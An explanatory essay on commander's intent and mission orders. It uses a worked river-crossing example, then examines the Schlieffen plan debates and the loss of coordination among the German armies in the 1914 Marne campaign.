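An American intent statement may have three parts. The *purpose* is the broader reason for the operation, and it links the unit's work to what the next commander up wants. It should go beyond the immediate reason for the task, which the mission statement already gives. *Key tasks* are things the force as a whole must do to achieve the result, such as controlling a piece of ground or having some effect on the enemy, not assignments for particular units. The commander gives a reason for each, so that a subordinate whose own task has become pointless can look for another way to help. The *end state* is the set of conditions the commander wants for friendly troops, the enemy, the ground and the civilians on it when the operation is over.

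The intent should fit into one short paragraph. Commanders write it themselves and, if they can, deliver it in person so that subordinates can ask what it means. Field Marshal Slim, who commanded British and Indian troops in Burma, never wrote a whole operation order during the war, but he always drafted the paragraph stating his intention.

The manual's historical model is a letter that Ulysses Grant sent to William Sherman in April 1864, during the American Civil War. Grant wanted Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and then get as far into enemy country as he could, damaging its resources. He wrote that he would not lay down a plan of campaign, only "the work it is desirable to have done", but he asked Sherman to send him a plan as soon as possible. Sherman replied within a week and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or against General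 Banks, another Union commander. Sherman had inferred this task from what Grant wrote about working all parts of the army together. Armies now call such a reply a *backbrief*, in which a subordinate tells the superior how he or she understands the task and plans to carry it out.

Grant's letter also set limits. A subordinate who reads that the aim is to break up an army can rule out a long march to capture a town, even if the town would be easy to take. American doctrine likewise treats the intent as both a limit on subordinates' initiative and a source of ideas for using it.

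### Why two levels up?

The U.S. Army wants each commander to understand the intent of the commanders one and two levels up. A battalion commander, for example, should know the intent of both the brigade and division commanders. A brigade commander should also write an intent that company commanders, two levels down, can easily remember.

The manual gives fairly general reasons for this, that it helps units work towards the same end and gives subordinates a basis for decisions. A more specific reason is that the brigade's plan can fail too. In the example of the battalion at the river, suppose the enemy escapes along the road before dawn. If the battalion commander knows only that the brigade wants to cut the road, the battalion could succeed in cutting it and still achieve nothing. A commander who also knows that the division wants to destroy the enemy force can see that the road no longer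 matters and suggest a pursuit.

A commander's intent can also help neighbouring units predict each other's actions. Two battalions on either side of the boundary between two brigades report to different brigade commanders, who may have given them quite different tasks. The lowest commander they share is the division commander, two levels up. If both battalions know what the division commander wants, each has some chance of guessing what the other will do when the radios fail.

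Adding the intent of the corps and army commanders would be less useful. A corps commander's purpose is probably too broad to help anyone choose between a ford and a bridge, and each added paragraph gives tired subordinates more to remember.

### One order, written twice

Here is how the brigade might order its battalion across the river in detail:

> 1st Battalion will leave camp at 03:00 and march by the eastern track to the bridge. The companies will start crossing at 05:00 in the order A, B, C, Support. The whole battalion will be in the orchard on the far bank by 06:00 and will wait there for further orders.

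And here is the same operation as a mission order with intent:

> *Situation.* Scouts saw the bridge standing at dusk, but nobody has checked it since. We expect the enemy to withdraw along the road after dawn. The division commander intends to destroy this enemy force before it rejoins the rest of its army.
>
> *Mission.* 1st Battalion crosses the river by 06:00 so that the brigade can cut the road before the enemy withdraws along it.
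>
> *Brigade commander's intent.* I want to trap the enemy so that the division can destroy him. The brigade must block the road to stop his escape, and keep its two attacking battalions close together so that he cannot beat them one at a time. At the end, we hold the road with both battalions, and the enemy is still cut off from the rest of his army and within range of our guns.
>
> *Coordinating instructions.* 2nd Battalion attacks from the north at 06:00. The railway is the boundary between the battalions, and neither crosses it without the other's agreement. The guns shell the far bank upstream of the mill until 05:50. Nobody enters that area before then unless brigade confirms that the guns have stopped. Report when your first company crosses, or at once if you cannot be across by 06:00.

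The battalion reaches the river at 04:15 and finds the bridge down. Patrols discover a ford upstream that comes out beyond the mill. The commander now has several questions, and one of the two orders is much more useful than the other for answering them.

| The commander's question | From the detailed order | From the mission order |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have to be this bridge? | Apparently | No, any crossing will do |
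| Is the ford safe to use? | No information | Not before 05:50, unless brigade stops the guns |
| Who suffers if the battalion is late? | No information | 2nd Battalion, which attacks at 06:00 and may be alone |
| Is it worth crossing at 07:00? | No information | Yes, if the enemy has not yet escaped along the road |
| What if the enemy has already gone? | Wait in the orchard | Tell brigade, because the division may want a pursuit |

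The missing information about the guns is the most dangerous gap. The staff officer who wrote the detailed order had no need to mention them, because the battalion would stay clear of the shells if it kept to its route. If the battalion leaves the route, it loses that protection without its commander knowing. Under the 1906 rule, he would be right to change an order that no longer fit the situation, but he might then march his men into their own side's fire.

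The mission order does not solve his problem either. If the guns stop at 05:50, he has ten minutes to get a battalion through a ford, which is not enough. But at 04:15 he knows to ask brigade to end the shelling beyond the mill earlier. If he cannot reach brigade, he still has to choose between looking for another crossing and crossing late. The intent gives him a reason to hurry, because the other battalion may be alone on the far side, and to join it rather than set off down the road by himself.

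A careful staff could have added a line to the detailed order saying that if the bridge is down, the troops will use the ford and the guns will stop at 05:00. Armies call a prepared alternative like this a *branch*. For this one event, it works better than any statement of intent because the gunners have agreed to it in advance. But somebody has to foresee each event and work out a response to it, such as using the ford.

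The mission order also sets a deadline, a boundary, a forbidden area and two occasions for reporting. The paragraph that imposes most of them is the longest in the order. The ban on entering the shelled area is an *authority limit*, something the battalion may not do without permission, whatever the goal. The U.S. Army calls such devices control measures when they regulate where and when units move or fire. It wants commanders to keep them few, but to put enough checkpoints and reference lines on the map that subordinates have shared reference points when they leave the plan. A commander who has to change his route in the dark can then tell the gunners where he is going in a few words.

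Sonnenberger observes that German orders tend to give each unit the bare minimum of tasks and a single purpose, whereas American mission orders often attach detailed directives and a purpose to each of several tasks. But a shorter order is not always better. If the brigade had written only the mission sentence, its battalion would have been free to use the ford and would have known why crossing mattered, but it would have known no more about the guns than it did from the detailed order.

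## What was the Schlieffen plan?

In August 1914, the German army went to war with what many people consider the most rigid plan in history, even though it had taught its officers to depart from orders. Its right wing was to march through Belgium into northern France, get behind the French army and destroy it, after which most of the troops would turn against Russia. The attack failed within six weeks. We can't tell whether the generals didn't follow the plan or the plan couldn't work without knowing what the plan was, and people use the name "Schlieffen plan" for at least three things.

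Count Alfred von Schlieffen was chief of the General Staff from 1891 until the end of 1905. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, was the nephew of the Moltke who rewrote the *Instructions for Large Unit Commanders*.

| | What it was | What it settled | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of 1905 | Schlieffen's essay on a war against France alone | The direction of the attack and the number of corps for each part | Any deadline, and how to fight Russia at the same time |
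| Yearly deployment plans | The General Staff's working plans, which it replaced every April | Which armies assembled where, and which trains took them there | Most of what the armies did after they arrived |
| Moltke's plan of 1914 | The deployment plan in force that August, with Moltke's ideas for the campaign | The assembly, the seizure of Luxembourg and Liège, and the wheel through Belgium | How the armies would fight the French once they met them |

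### From the memorandum to Moltke's plan

In *The Schlieffen Plan (1905)*, published by German History in Documents and Images, Schlieffen is less confident than the legend suggests. He expected the French to stay behind their fortresses between Belfort and Verdun because they could not count on Russian help. He wanted to go round the fortresses through Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. If the French fell back, the German right wing would keep moving round their flank, passing west and south of Paris if necessary, and push them towards Switzerland.

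Schlieffen admitted that he did not know where the French would meet the attack, or whether they would wait for it. He also expected the Germans to be "too weak to continue operations in this direction" by the time they had to go round Paris. He therefore asked for at least eight new corps. If the French invaded Germany instead, he advised changing the plan as little as possible, since he was sure they would soon turn back to face the greater danger.

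The deployment plans were much more varied. According to Terence Zuber, a historian and former U.S. Army major, Schlieffen had one plan in October 1899 with 58 divisions in the west and 10 in the east, and another with 45 and 23. Zuber also describes a plan for 1900/01 that sent 44 divisions east and 24 west. By the autumn of 1913, according to The Open University's *What was the Schlieffen Plan*, the General Staff had abandoned every alternative to attacking in the west.

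Moltke kept the march through Belgium but left the Netherlands alone. He expected a British blockade and wanted a neutral "windpipe" through which Germany could go on trading. Avoiding Dutch territory meant his two northernmost armies, about 600,000 men, had to squeeze through a gap 19 kilometres wide, with the Belgian fortress of Liège in the way. Six brigades therefore had to seize Liège in the first days of the war, before their reservists arrived. Moltke also strengthened the southern wing, because he thought the French would probably attack in Lorraine.

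### What the timetable fixed

The General Staff planned the railways in the most detail. According to *Railroads During Mobilization-4*, part of a web history of the German army, the staff reviewed the military timetable every year. A standard train carried 600 tons, with up to 40 men or eight horses to a freight car. Trains ran at only 30 kilometres an hour on the main lines, to leave slack for breakdowns. On double track, they ran 20 minutes apart.

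First, the railways took reservists and equipment to their units. The staff scheduled 20,800 transports for this. The main deployment began on the evening of the fifth day. *Railroads During Mobilization-5* puts the needs of an army corps at about 140 trains, or a week's traffic at the usual 20 trains a day. A reserve corps, which had less equipment, needed about 85.

Writers often say the deployment took 11,000 trains in 312 hours, or one train every 1.7 minutes for 13 days. *The backbone of total war* (2017), a popular account, gives 11,100 trains carrying 3.1 million soldiers and 860,000 horses, but over three weeks, so the exact period is uncertain. Other figures for the deployment also call for caution. *Railroads During Mobilization-5* has 2,150 trains crossing one bridge at Cologne between 2 and 8 August, ten minutes apart, but at that spacing they would have needed 15 days. Nobody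 seems to dispute that the deployment ran almost exactly to schedule.

The plan was looser once the troops left the trains, but still demanding. Sonnenberger explains that in 1866 and 1870, Prussian armies advanced towards the enemy, and whichever unit met the enemy first held them in place while neighbouring units marched towards the gunfire. In 1914, several armies had to wheel through Belgium side by side on a schedule, which required much more synchronization. Sonnenberger finds no sign that anyone discussed this change, and neither of the army's main manuals allowed for it. The army commanders therefore had to carry out a closely timed movement with rules and habits suited to a looser one.

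### Could Moltke have turned the army east?

The Kaiser signed the mobilization order on 1 August 1914. Soon afterwards, a telegram from his ambassador in London raised hopes that France might stay neutral, and the Kaiser asked Moltke to send the army east against Russia alone. Moltke said this was impossible because it would produce an "unorganized mass of armed men" in the east without proper food or supplies. He also didn't believe France would stay neutral. He noted that day that he had told the Foreign Office years before that Germany would have to declare war on France immediately if Russia declared war and France's attitude was in doubt.

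Moltke was right that he couldn't redirect the whole deployment at once. The railway department had started calculating a faster timetable in the autumn of 1913 and had not finished it by August 1914, so it could hardly have written a new one for the whole army in a few days. But very few troops had left. The main deployment was not due to start until the evening of 6 August, and before then the railways mostly had to bring units up to strength, which a war in either direction would have required. Moltke needed an eastern timetable, but his own staff had stopped keeping one the year before.

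Even with a timetable, moving the army east would have been slow. Zuber counts only three railway lines for the 44 divisions of the 1900/01 plan. If two divisions made a corps, they needed about 3,080 trains, or 140 per corps. At one train every 20 minutes, three lines could carry 216 trains a day, so the move would have taken at least 14 days. At the 660 trains a day that the staff planned for its 13 western lines, the same move would have taken about five days. The eastern lines may have improved by 1914, but probably not enough to match the western ones.

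Moltke could also have taken the less drastic option of letting the trains run west, keeping the troops behind the frontier, and moving some of them east later. The staff had practised such transfers. In Schlieffen's last war game, at the end of 1905, he sent 22 divisions to East Prussia by rail in the middle of the campaign and counterattacked three days after the Russians attacked. But if Moltke waited and France then joined the war, the Belgians would have had time to prepare at Liège, and he might have lost the only route for his two northern armies. That was a serious military reason not to wait, but it does not mean that the trains could not be turned round.

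Railway timetables did not necessarily cause the war. In a chapter of *The Schlieffen Plan* (Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross, 2014), Klaus Hildebrand argues that politicians made the final decisions in 1914. France was also Russia's ally, so a German attack in the east would probably have led to war in the west. However, the German chancellor apparently learned only on 1 August how little room the deployment schedule left for diplomacy.

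### Was there a plan to spoil?

After the war, former staff officers argued that Moltke, who had died in 1916, had ruined a winning plan. Hermann von Kuhl, former chief of staff of the First Army, wrote in 1920 that Schlieffen's plan would "inevitably" have brought victory if the army had followed it. Historians at the Reichsarchiv, the state archive that wrote the official history, took the same view. Mombauer, in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, considers Wilhelm Groener, who ran the army's railways in 1914, the main creator of this legend.

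The Reichsarchiv also controlled the evidence. In 1934 a retired general asked it to publish a memorandum Schlieffen had written in 1912. Wolfgang Foerster, a leading defender of Schlieffen, refused because the memorandum would show that Schlieffen had wanted to march through the Netherlands, which would weaken Germany's case that it had not caused the war. British bombers destroyed most of the original plans in 1945.

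The historian Gerhard Ritter published the 1905 memorandum in 1956 and blamed the plan itself. He thought Schlieffen had bet everything on one kind of campaign and tried to determine its whole course in advance. He blamed Germany's political leaders even more, for accepting the plan without seriously discussing the implications of invading neutral countries.

Zuber went further in 1999, and later in his book *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan*, arguing that the memorandum had never been a war plan and that the defeated generals had presented it as one after 1918 to excuse themselves. The memorandum dealt with a war against France alone and used 96 divisions when Germany had 72. In Schlieffen's war games, the Germans usually waited for the enemy to attack and then struck back near their own railways. Zuber thought Schlieffen wrote the memorandum to get a bigger army. That motive is plausible,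 since France trained around 85 percent of its eligible men each year and Germany about 55 percent, according to Draper, in *War Planning, Mobilization and the War of Movement in 1914*.

In *Absolute Numbers* (2014) and several earlier articles, Terence Holmes defended the memorandum as a real plan that grew out of Schlieffen's previous work on the western front. Robert Foley answered Zuber with evidence from the staff rides, exercises in which officers worked through a campaign on the ground. Gerhard Gross found copies of maps from Schlieffen's last staff ride, which showed German forces going around Paris on both sides. But he agreed with Zuber that the memorandum was not a detailed operations plan, and described it as guidance for Schlieffen's successor.

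Mombauer's strongest point against Zuber is that people were already talking about Schlieffen's plan before and during the war. On 10 September 1914 the war minister, Falkenhayn, wrote in his diary that "Schlieffen's notes have come to an end, and so have the wits of Moltke." Falkenhayn, who replaced Moltke four days later, was hardly a neutral witness, but he wrote this too early to be repeating an excuse that others invented after 1918. We cannot tell from the entry which document he meant or whether he had read it.

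### Too few soldiers and too few roads

Holmes compares the 48½ corps in the memorandum with the 34 that Moltke used in the west in 1914. Zuber gives nearly the same figures in divisions, 96 and 68. The two men disagree about whether Schlieffen could have raised the extra troops. Holmes thinks he could have formed them from trained reservists, while Zuber calls them "ghost divisions". Christian Stachelbeck accepts in *Moltke, Helmuth Johannes Ludwig von* (1914-1918-online, 2016) that the General Staff's plans relied on some forces that existed only on paper.

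These numbers make it possible to test the charge against Moltke. In the memorandum, Schlieffen put about seven times as many corps in the main attack as on the southern flank. Draper gives the ratio under Moltke as three to one. The table applies both ratios to the army of 1914.

| | Main attack | Southern flank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum, without the new corps | 35½ | 5 | 40½ |
| Army of 1914 at Moltke's ratio | 25½ | 8½ | 34 |
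| Army of 1914 at Schlieffen's ratio | About 30 | About 4 | 34 |

If Moltke had kept Schlieffen's ratio, the main attack would have gained about four corps. It would still have been more than five corps short of what Schlieffen wanted, even without counting the new corps he wanted to add, most of them also for the right wing. Counting all corps as equal is crude, and four more might have mattered in a particular battle. But Moltke could not have produced Schlieffen's army by moving troops from the left wing to the right. Even adding the ten divisions he left in East Prussia would have brought his total to only about 39 corps.

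More troops might not have helped, because they would have had to march from the railways into France. Eight new corps the size of reserve corps would have needed about 680 trains, roughly one day's traffic on the western lines, though fewer of those lines led to the far right. The roads were probably a bigger problem than the railways. The British historian John Keegan pointed out that a corps filled about 29 kilometres of road and could march about 32 kilometres in a day. Schlieffen's memorandum has eight corps crossing the Meuse below Liège on five roads, which puts about 46 kilometres of soldiers on each road. The last soldiers would start nearly a day and a half after the first, and seven reserve corps were to follow the eight.

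The columns could spread out once past Liège, so the crossing does not prove that the whole march was impossible. But extra corps would have made the queue longer before they could reinforce the front. Martin van Creveld, who studied the army's supplies, concluded that shortages did not cause the defeat on the Marne in September 1914, but that the Germans could not have pursued the French very far if they had won.

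Mombauer writes that Germany went to war in 1914 with Moltke's plan, which contained much of Schlieffen's, and Draper thinks "Moltke Plan" may be the better name. Most historians now reject both Zuber's claim that the Schlieffen plan was a postwar myth and the older story that Schlieffen left Moltke, his successor, a complete and reliable plan for a two-front war.

Whether the First Army disobeyed the Schlieffen plan depends on what the name refers to. At the end of August 1914, the army turned to pass east of Paris. This looks like a failure to follow the plan if the plan is Schlieffen's memorandum, which sent troops round the west of the city. Holmes argues that Moltke followed Schlieffen's route until he could go no further without the army Schlieffen's plan required. If he is right, a fully obedient First Army would have stopped at the same point, and it is more useful to ask how well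 its commander worked with the neighbouring armies on the route that was still open.

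## Why did the German right wing lose coordination in 1914?

Three German armies marched side by side through Belgium in August 1914. By 8 September a gap of about 50 kilometres had opened between two of them, and British and French troops were moving into it. Both German armies retreated the next day, and Germany lost its chance of a quick victory in the west. The armies lost coordination even though no commander had mutinied or run away. Sonnenberger examines seven decisions that the OHL and the army commanders faced between 8 August and 9 September, and judges that they acted professionally each time on what they knew.

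### Three commanders and a distant headquarters

The German line was to swing through Belgium like a gate hinged near Metz, so the army on the outer edge had the longest march.

| Army | Commander | Men at the start | Place on the right wing | How he understood his task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Alexander von Kluck | 320,000 | Outer edge | Get round the end of the whole enemy line |
| Second | Karl von Bülow | 260,000 | Middle | Surround the French army in front of him, with his neighbours' help |
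| Third | Max von Hausen | 180,000 | Inner edge | Support Bülow and keep in touch with the Fourth Army |

Kluck and Bülow disliked working together. *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik*, an essay in a web history of the German army, describes Kluck as a risk-taker and Bülow as a formalistic drillmaster. They also disagreed about the campaign. To go around the whole enemy line, the outer army had to stay wide, but to surround one French army, it had to close in whenever its neighbour was fighting. The German supreme command (OHL) never told them which goal had priority.

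The OHL also changed its mind about whether Kluck's First Army was under Bülow's command. According to *Timeline*, a chronology from the same web history, the deployment orders of 2 August put Kluck under Bülow only for the fighting around Liège. On 17 August, an OHL order quoted in *August 17, 1914* put him under Bülow again "during the advance north of the Meuse". Sonnenberger dates his release to 27 August, and *Timeline* dates it to 1 September. The earlier date is more likely, because Sonnenberger relies on the German official history and *Timeline* cites no source. On either date, Kluck was independent before he crossed the Marne. Hausen was never under Bülow. The OHL had wanted Bülow to command all three armies, but Hausen was senior to him and a Saxon, so the two had to proceed by agreement.

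The OHL moved from Berlin to Koblenz, about 250 kilometres from the right wing, on 17 August, and to a small school in Luxembourg on 30 August. One of Moltke's aims was to keep the Kaiser, whose amateurism alarmed him, away from the running of the war. Moltke's operations department had 12 officers for eight armies on two fronts. Telephone lines did not keep up with the advance, so most messages went by wireless and had to be encrypted, relayed and decrypted. In late August an army waited ten and a half hours for the OHL to answer a message. By the end, according to Sonnenberger, a message could take 24 hours each way. An army marching 30 kilometres a day could then cover 60 kilometres between sending a report and receiving an order based on it.

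Moltke had foreseen the problem. He wrote before the war that if each army pursued its own objectives, the supreme commander would have given up control of them.

### From Liège to the Sambre

The two northern armies could not advance until the Germans took Liège. If the surprise attack failed, they would have to march through the Netherlands and give up the neutral trade route that Moltke wanted to keep. The attackers expected up to 9,000 defenders and met 30,000. On 8 August they held the citadel, but the Belgians still held most of the forts. The corps doing the fighting had no signals detachment, so Bülow and the OHL heard rumours of both triumph and catastrophe. They did know that the heavy siege guns were four days away.

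Bülow, with Moltke's consent, stopped the infantry assaults, doubled the attacking force and waited for the guns. The last forts surrendered on 16 August and the main advance began on the 18th. Sonnenberger could not establish whether Moltke agreed before or after Bülow acted, although the choice could have brought another country into the war. Leaving the decision to the man nearest the battle worked well here, but conditions were unusually easy because the front was not moving and the neighbouring armies were still waiting to start.

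By 22 August the three armies were approaching the Sambre and the Meuse in a wide arc. They knew where the French Fifth Army was but not where the British were. The OHL supposed, partly from articles in *The Times*, that the British were assembling around Lille. Kluck wanted to keep marching south-west to get round the British. Bülow wanted both neighbouring armies to help him surround the French, so he ordered Kluck to move in closer and asked Hausen to be ready to attack on the 23rd.

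Kluck telephoned the OHL, on a very bad line, to ask whether he was still under Bülow. Lieutenant Colonel Tappen, one of Moltke's department heads, told him that he was. Sonnenberger considers Kluck's doubts far-fetched, but the order of 17 August left room for them because it did not specify where "the advance north of the Meuse" would end. Kluck protested that his army's role was too important for it to be under Bülow, and nobody settled the matter.

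The British turned out to be directly in front of Kluck, at Mons. Kluck beat them and Bülow beat the French Fifth Army, but both enemies got away. *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 2* attributes their escape to the two generals aiming at different targets. The wider march Kluck had wanted might have taken him around the British, though he had wanted it because he thought they were somewhere else.

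On 23 August Hausen, by contrast, tried to satisfy everyone. He was about to cross the Meuse at Dinant when Bülow asked him to send his right wing towards Mettet to help the Second Army. The commander of the Fourth Army, on his other side, suggested going south of Dinant and then west, to cut the French Fifth Army off from its neighbour. Hausen spent the night weighing the two requests. Moltke's order to take the southern route arrived at dawn, when the attack on Dinant had already begun. His Third Army split into three parts, none strong enough to complete the encirclement. An answer from the OHL took ten hours, so Hausen would have had to choose between his neighbours himself, without having been told which aim took priority.

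### The pursuit

In the last week of August the army commanders reported victory along the whole front. In short wireless messages, they stressed success and left out details such as the number of prisoners and captured guns, which would have shown whether the enemy was collapsing or merely retreating. Moltke had doubts but still took two corps from the Second and Third Armies and sent them to East Prussia. They arrived after the Germans had won the battle of Tannenberg.

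On 27 August Moltke ordered a general pursuit. The First Army was to march west of the river Oise towards the lower Seine, guard the right flank of the whole advance, and help the Second Army if necessary. The Second Army was to head for Paris and the Third for Château-Thierry, on the Marne. Sonnenberger thinks Moltke read the situation correctly. The OHL had formed its picture partly by listening in on the cavalry's wireless reports to the armies. But the order gave Kluck's First Army two tasks that could conflict, and two days later they did.

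On 29 August the French Fifth Army turned and attacked Bülow near Saint-Quentin and Guise. Bülow asked for help. Kluck had just been fighting scattered enemy units and could not rule out a threat to the flank, so he sent one division and continued south-west. By the 30th he knew that those units had fled and nothing else stood in front of him. He turned south to support Bülow, which took his army east of Paris.

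Kluck claimed that he informed Moltke that evening and received his approval. Sonnenberger believes him, because the OHL soon afterwards approved a southward march by the Third Army and told Hausen that the Second would keep in line with him. This would make little sense if Moltke still wanted the First Army to go west of Paris. According to the German official history, however, Kluck's turn was approved because the Third Army had turned and the others had to do the same to keep the front together. In his memoir, excerpted in *Alexander von Kluck on the First Battle of the Marne, September 1914* (1920), Kluck also infers at one point from a later order that the OHL had "evidently" approved. Moltke probably accepted the turn, but it is less clear that anyone asked him to choose it. The turn was good for the armies' coordination in any case, since it brought Kluck closer to Bülow.

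### Crossing the Marne

Kluck then chased the French for three days. Bülow spent one of them preparing to attack the fortress of La Fère and fell a day behind. The OHL, whose information was more than a day old, did not realize how far apart they were. On the evening of 2 September it ordered the armies to drive the French south-east, away from Paris. The First Army was to follow the Second "in echelon" (behind and to one side) and protect the flank.

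When Kluck received the order that night, he was a day's march ahead of Bülow's army, which he was supposed to follow. To obey, he would have had to stop for two days, one to let Bülow catch up and another to let him get ahead. Only Kluck's First Army was close enough to strike the retreating French in the flank. Kluck decided that he could not both follow Bülow and drive the French away from Paris, and he chose to go after the French. He crossed the Marne on 3 September and left the IV Reserve Corps to guard against Paris. That corps was short of a brigade, which the governor of Brussels had kept.

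Sonnenberger considers Kluck's action a proper use of initiative, arguing that Kluck knew more about the situation than Moltke, served the main purpose of the order and told the OHL and the neighbouring armies what he was doing. *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 2* calls it sophistry, close to outright disobedience, and says Kluck did not inform Moltke until 4 September. Tappen called it disobedience at the time and urged Moltke to consider dismissing Kluck. Moltke refused, citing Auftragstaktik.

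Kluck's own account makes his decision harder to defend, because it shows that he risked the flank of the whole German army while believing he lacked the troops to cover it. He wrote that he thought driving the French across the Marne and the Seine would be difficult and risky and would probably not produce a decisive victory, and that the right wing needed another four or five divisions to guard against Paris. He complained that the OHL was not worried about the city, although its order had made him responsible for that flank. On 4 September he told the OHL by wireless that he could not carry out the order, that his men were at the limit of their endurance, and that he needed reinforcements. He also asked for news of the other armies and complained that they kept announcing great victories and then calling for help.

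Kluck had reason to complain about the lack of news. Nobody had told him that the German left wing was stuck in front of the French fortresses in Lorraine, which allowed the French to move troops from there to Paris by train. The German supreme command (OHL) had begun to notice such movements. On 4 September it gave up the pursuit on the right and ordered the First and Second Armies to turn and face Paris.

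| OHL's order | When it reached Kluck | Where his army was by then |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August: pursue south-west, beyond the Oise | Early on 28 August | Already heading that way |
| 2 September: follow the Second Army and guard the flank | Night of 2–3 September | A day's march ahead of the Second Army |
| 4 September: stay north of the Marne and face Paris | Morning of 5 September | South of the Marne and still advancing |

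*The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 3* argues that Moltke should have explained such a reversal to the army commanders in person, since most of them thought they were about to win. He sent staff officers instead. Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, who ran the OHL's intelligence section, reached the First Army on the evening of the 5th and described the true state of the left wing, to general amazement. He also softened the order, saying that the turn towards Paris "need not be hurried, but can be carried out at complete leisure".

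### The gap

The IV Reserve Corps was already fighting by then. Its commander, General von Gronau, had noticed troops of the new French Sixth Army moving towards him from Paris that day and attacked them without orders, although he was heavily outnumbered. His attack revealed the danger to Kluck a day before the French had planned to begin their offensive.

Kluck brought his corps back over the Marne one after another to face west. He meant to defeat the Sixth Army with counterattacks, not just hold it off. On 7 September he also took back two corps that had been standing in front of Bülow's right wing under Bülow's instructions, which left Bülow's flank open. Bülow, under attack from the south, had meanwhile pulled his right wing back behind a small river, the Petit Morin. His withdrawal widened the gap between the two armies, but Kluck did not know about it. Two corps of cavalry and a few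 other units had to cover the 50 kilometres between them.

The British advanced into the gap so cautiously that they covered only about 40 kilometres in three days. Kluck was counting on this slow advance and expected to beat the Sixth Army on 9 September, before the British became dangerous. Bülow saw the gap as a threat to his army's survival. The two commanders needed to decide together whether Kluck should finish his battle or come back, but messages between their armies were now failing as well, and neither commander had reported to Moltke for two days.

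### The Hentsch mission

On the morning of 8 September Moltke sent Hentsch out again, by car, to visit five armies on a round trip of more than 600 kilometres. Moltke gave him instructions orally. According to *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020), a blog, neither man took notes of their last conversation, and the only document from the time is a report Hentsch wrote on 15 September.

The Fifth, Fourth and Third Armies were confident. Hentsch reached Bülow's Second Army headquarters that evening and found the staff's vehicles parked facing the rear. Bülow told him that fighting and marching had burned his army "to cinder". Hentsch passed on the OHL's view that the First Army could not defeat the attack from Paris, and said that both armies would have to retreat. Bülow suggested that Kluck's First Army alone could fall back and close the gap. Hentsch replied that it was no longer capable of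 this, although he had not seen it since the battle began. They finally agreed that the Second Army could hold if the First came back to join it.

Early the next morning, airmen and patrols reported long enemy columns approaching the Marne, and Bülow ordered a retreat. In Sonnenberger's account, Hentsch had already left for the First Army by then. The German army's later inquiry found instead that Hentsch had agreed with the decision before he left.

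Hentsch arrived at Kluck's headquarters around midday and spoke to the chief of staff, Hermann von Kuhl. Kuhl thought the British were too slow to worry about and that his right wing was about to get round the French. He objected that a retreat would be very delicate because the army was exhausted and its units were mixed up. Hentsch answered that the Second Army's retreat was unalterable, and repeated the remark about cinders. He drew the line the First Army should retreat to on Kuhl's map in charcoal, and said he had full powers. Kluck was close by, but neither man sent for him, and he learned of the visit after Hentsch had gone. Kluck issued the order to retreat at two o'clock.

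His own army's records contain a minute of the meeting, in which Hentsch says that the French were forcing Bülow's right wing back. Bülow's wireless message announcing the retreat reached Kluck shortly after one o'clock. It gave the wrong destination for the Second Army's right flank, and a correction arrived only 20 hours later.

Hentsch asked for an inquiry in 1914, and the army held one in 1917. Edmonds's *The Hentsch Inquiry* (2024), a reprint of the British general's 1922 article, gives its findings in full. Ludendorff, who signed them, wrote that Moltke had authorized Hentsch to issue binding orders if the right wing had already begun to move back. In that case, Hentsch was to direct the movement so that it closed the gap. Since Bülow had begun to retreat, Hentsch had acted within his powers. He served on with distinction and died after a gallbladder operation in February 1918, although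 a rumour spread in Germany that he had been court-martialled and shot for giving an order without authority.

Hentsch claimed broader authority, writing that Moltke had charged him to order, if necessary, the retreat of the whole army to a line from Sainte-Menehould to Soissons. The inquiry accepted the narrower version, although Moltke was dead by then and had left nothing in writing to confirm it. Ludendorff left historians only the question of whether the retreat had been necessary. Custom supported Hentsch's claim to authority, since staff officers from headquarters had given orders in their chief's name in 1870. Kuhl, who had spent 22 years on the General Staff, knew this. He had also accepted Hentsch's authority on 5 September, when Hentsch let the First Army take its time over an unwelcome order.

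Even under the narrower version, Hentsch could give orders at Kluck's headquarters, because Bülow was retreating by then. His conduct the night before was more doubtful, because he argued for a retreat that Bülow had not yet decided on. He gave Bülow a gloomy opinion of the First Army, which he had last visited three days earlier, and then gave Kuhl a gloomy description of the Second. Bülow and Kluck each relied partly on this lieutenant colonel's account of the other's army when making a decision about their own.

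Kluck later argued that he had been about to win. But he conceded that once Bülow had retreated, the British and French could have come up behind him even if he had won. He might then have had to march away towards Amiens or Dieppe, cut off from the other armies. By midday on 9 September the First Army probably had to retreat, whoever ordered it.

### Joffre's control of the French armies

Joseph Joffre, the French commander-in-chief, began the war by attacking in the east. He lost the battles on the frontier and paid too little attention when Lanrezac, the commander of the Fifth Army, warned him about German strength in Belgium. After 24 August Joffre abandoned his plan and moved troops by rail from his right to his left. The number of divisions facing the German right wing rose from 17½ on 23 August to 41 on 6 September.

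Joffre also visited his commanders in person. On 28 August he ordered Lanrezac to counterattack at Guise. Lanrezac refused, with the German armies closing in on him and the British already too far back to cover his flank. Joffre first did what Moltke would have done and sent a staff officer to explain. When Lanrezac refused again, Joffre drove about 190 kilometres to Lanrezac's headquarters, ready to dismiss him on the spot. Lanrezac attacked and lost, but the battle delayed the Germans and gave the French Sixth Army time to assemble. Joffre dismissed him anyway a few days later. *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 4*, which tells this story, notes that Moltke had no personal contact with his army commanders between 2 August and 11 September.

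The British were not under Joffre's command. *Sir John French on the First Battle of the Marne, September 1914* records that Joffre told their commander on 5 September how he intended to use the Sixth Army. He went to British headquarters that day to make sure the British would join in. They moved slowly, but into the right place.

Joffre had advantages that Moltke lacked. He was falling back along his own telegraph lines and railways while the Germans were leaving theirs behind. He had only one front, a deputy who could run headquarters in his absence, and no emperor living with his staff. Moltke could still have spent two days on the road in early September, as he eventually did on the 11th. He would have lost contact with the Eastern Front while he travelled, but he already had little contact with his right wing.

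### Which explanation fits best?

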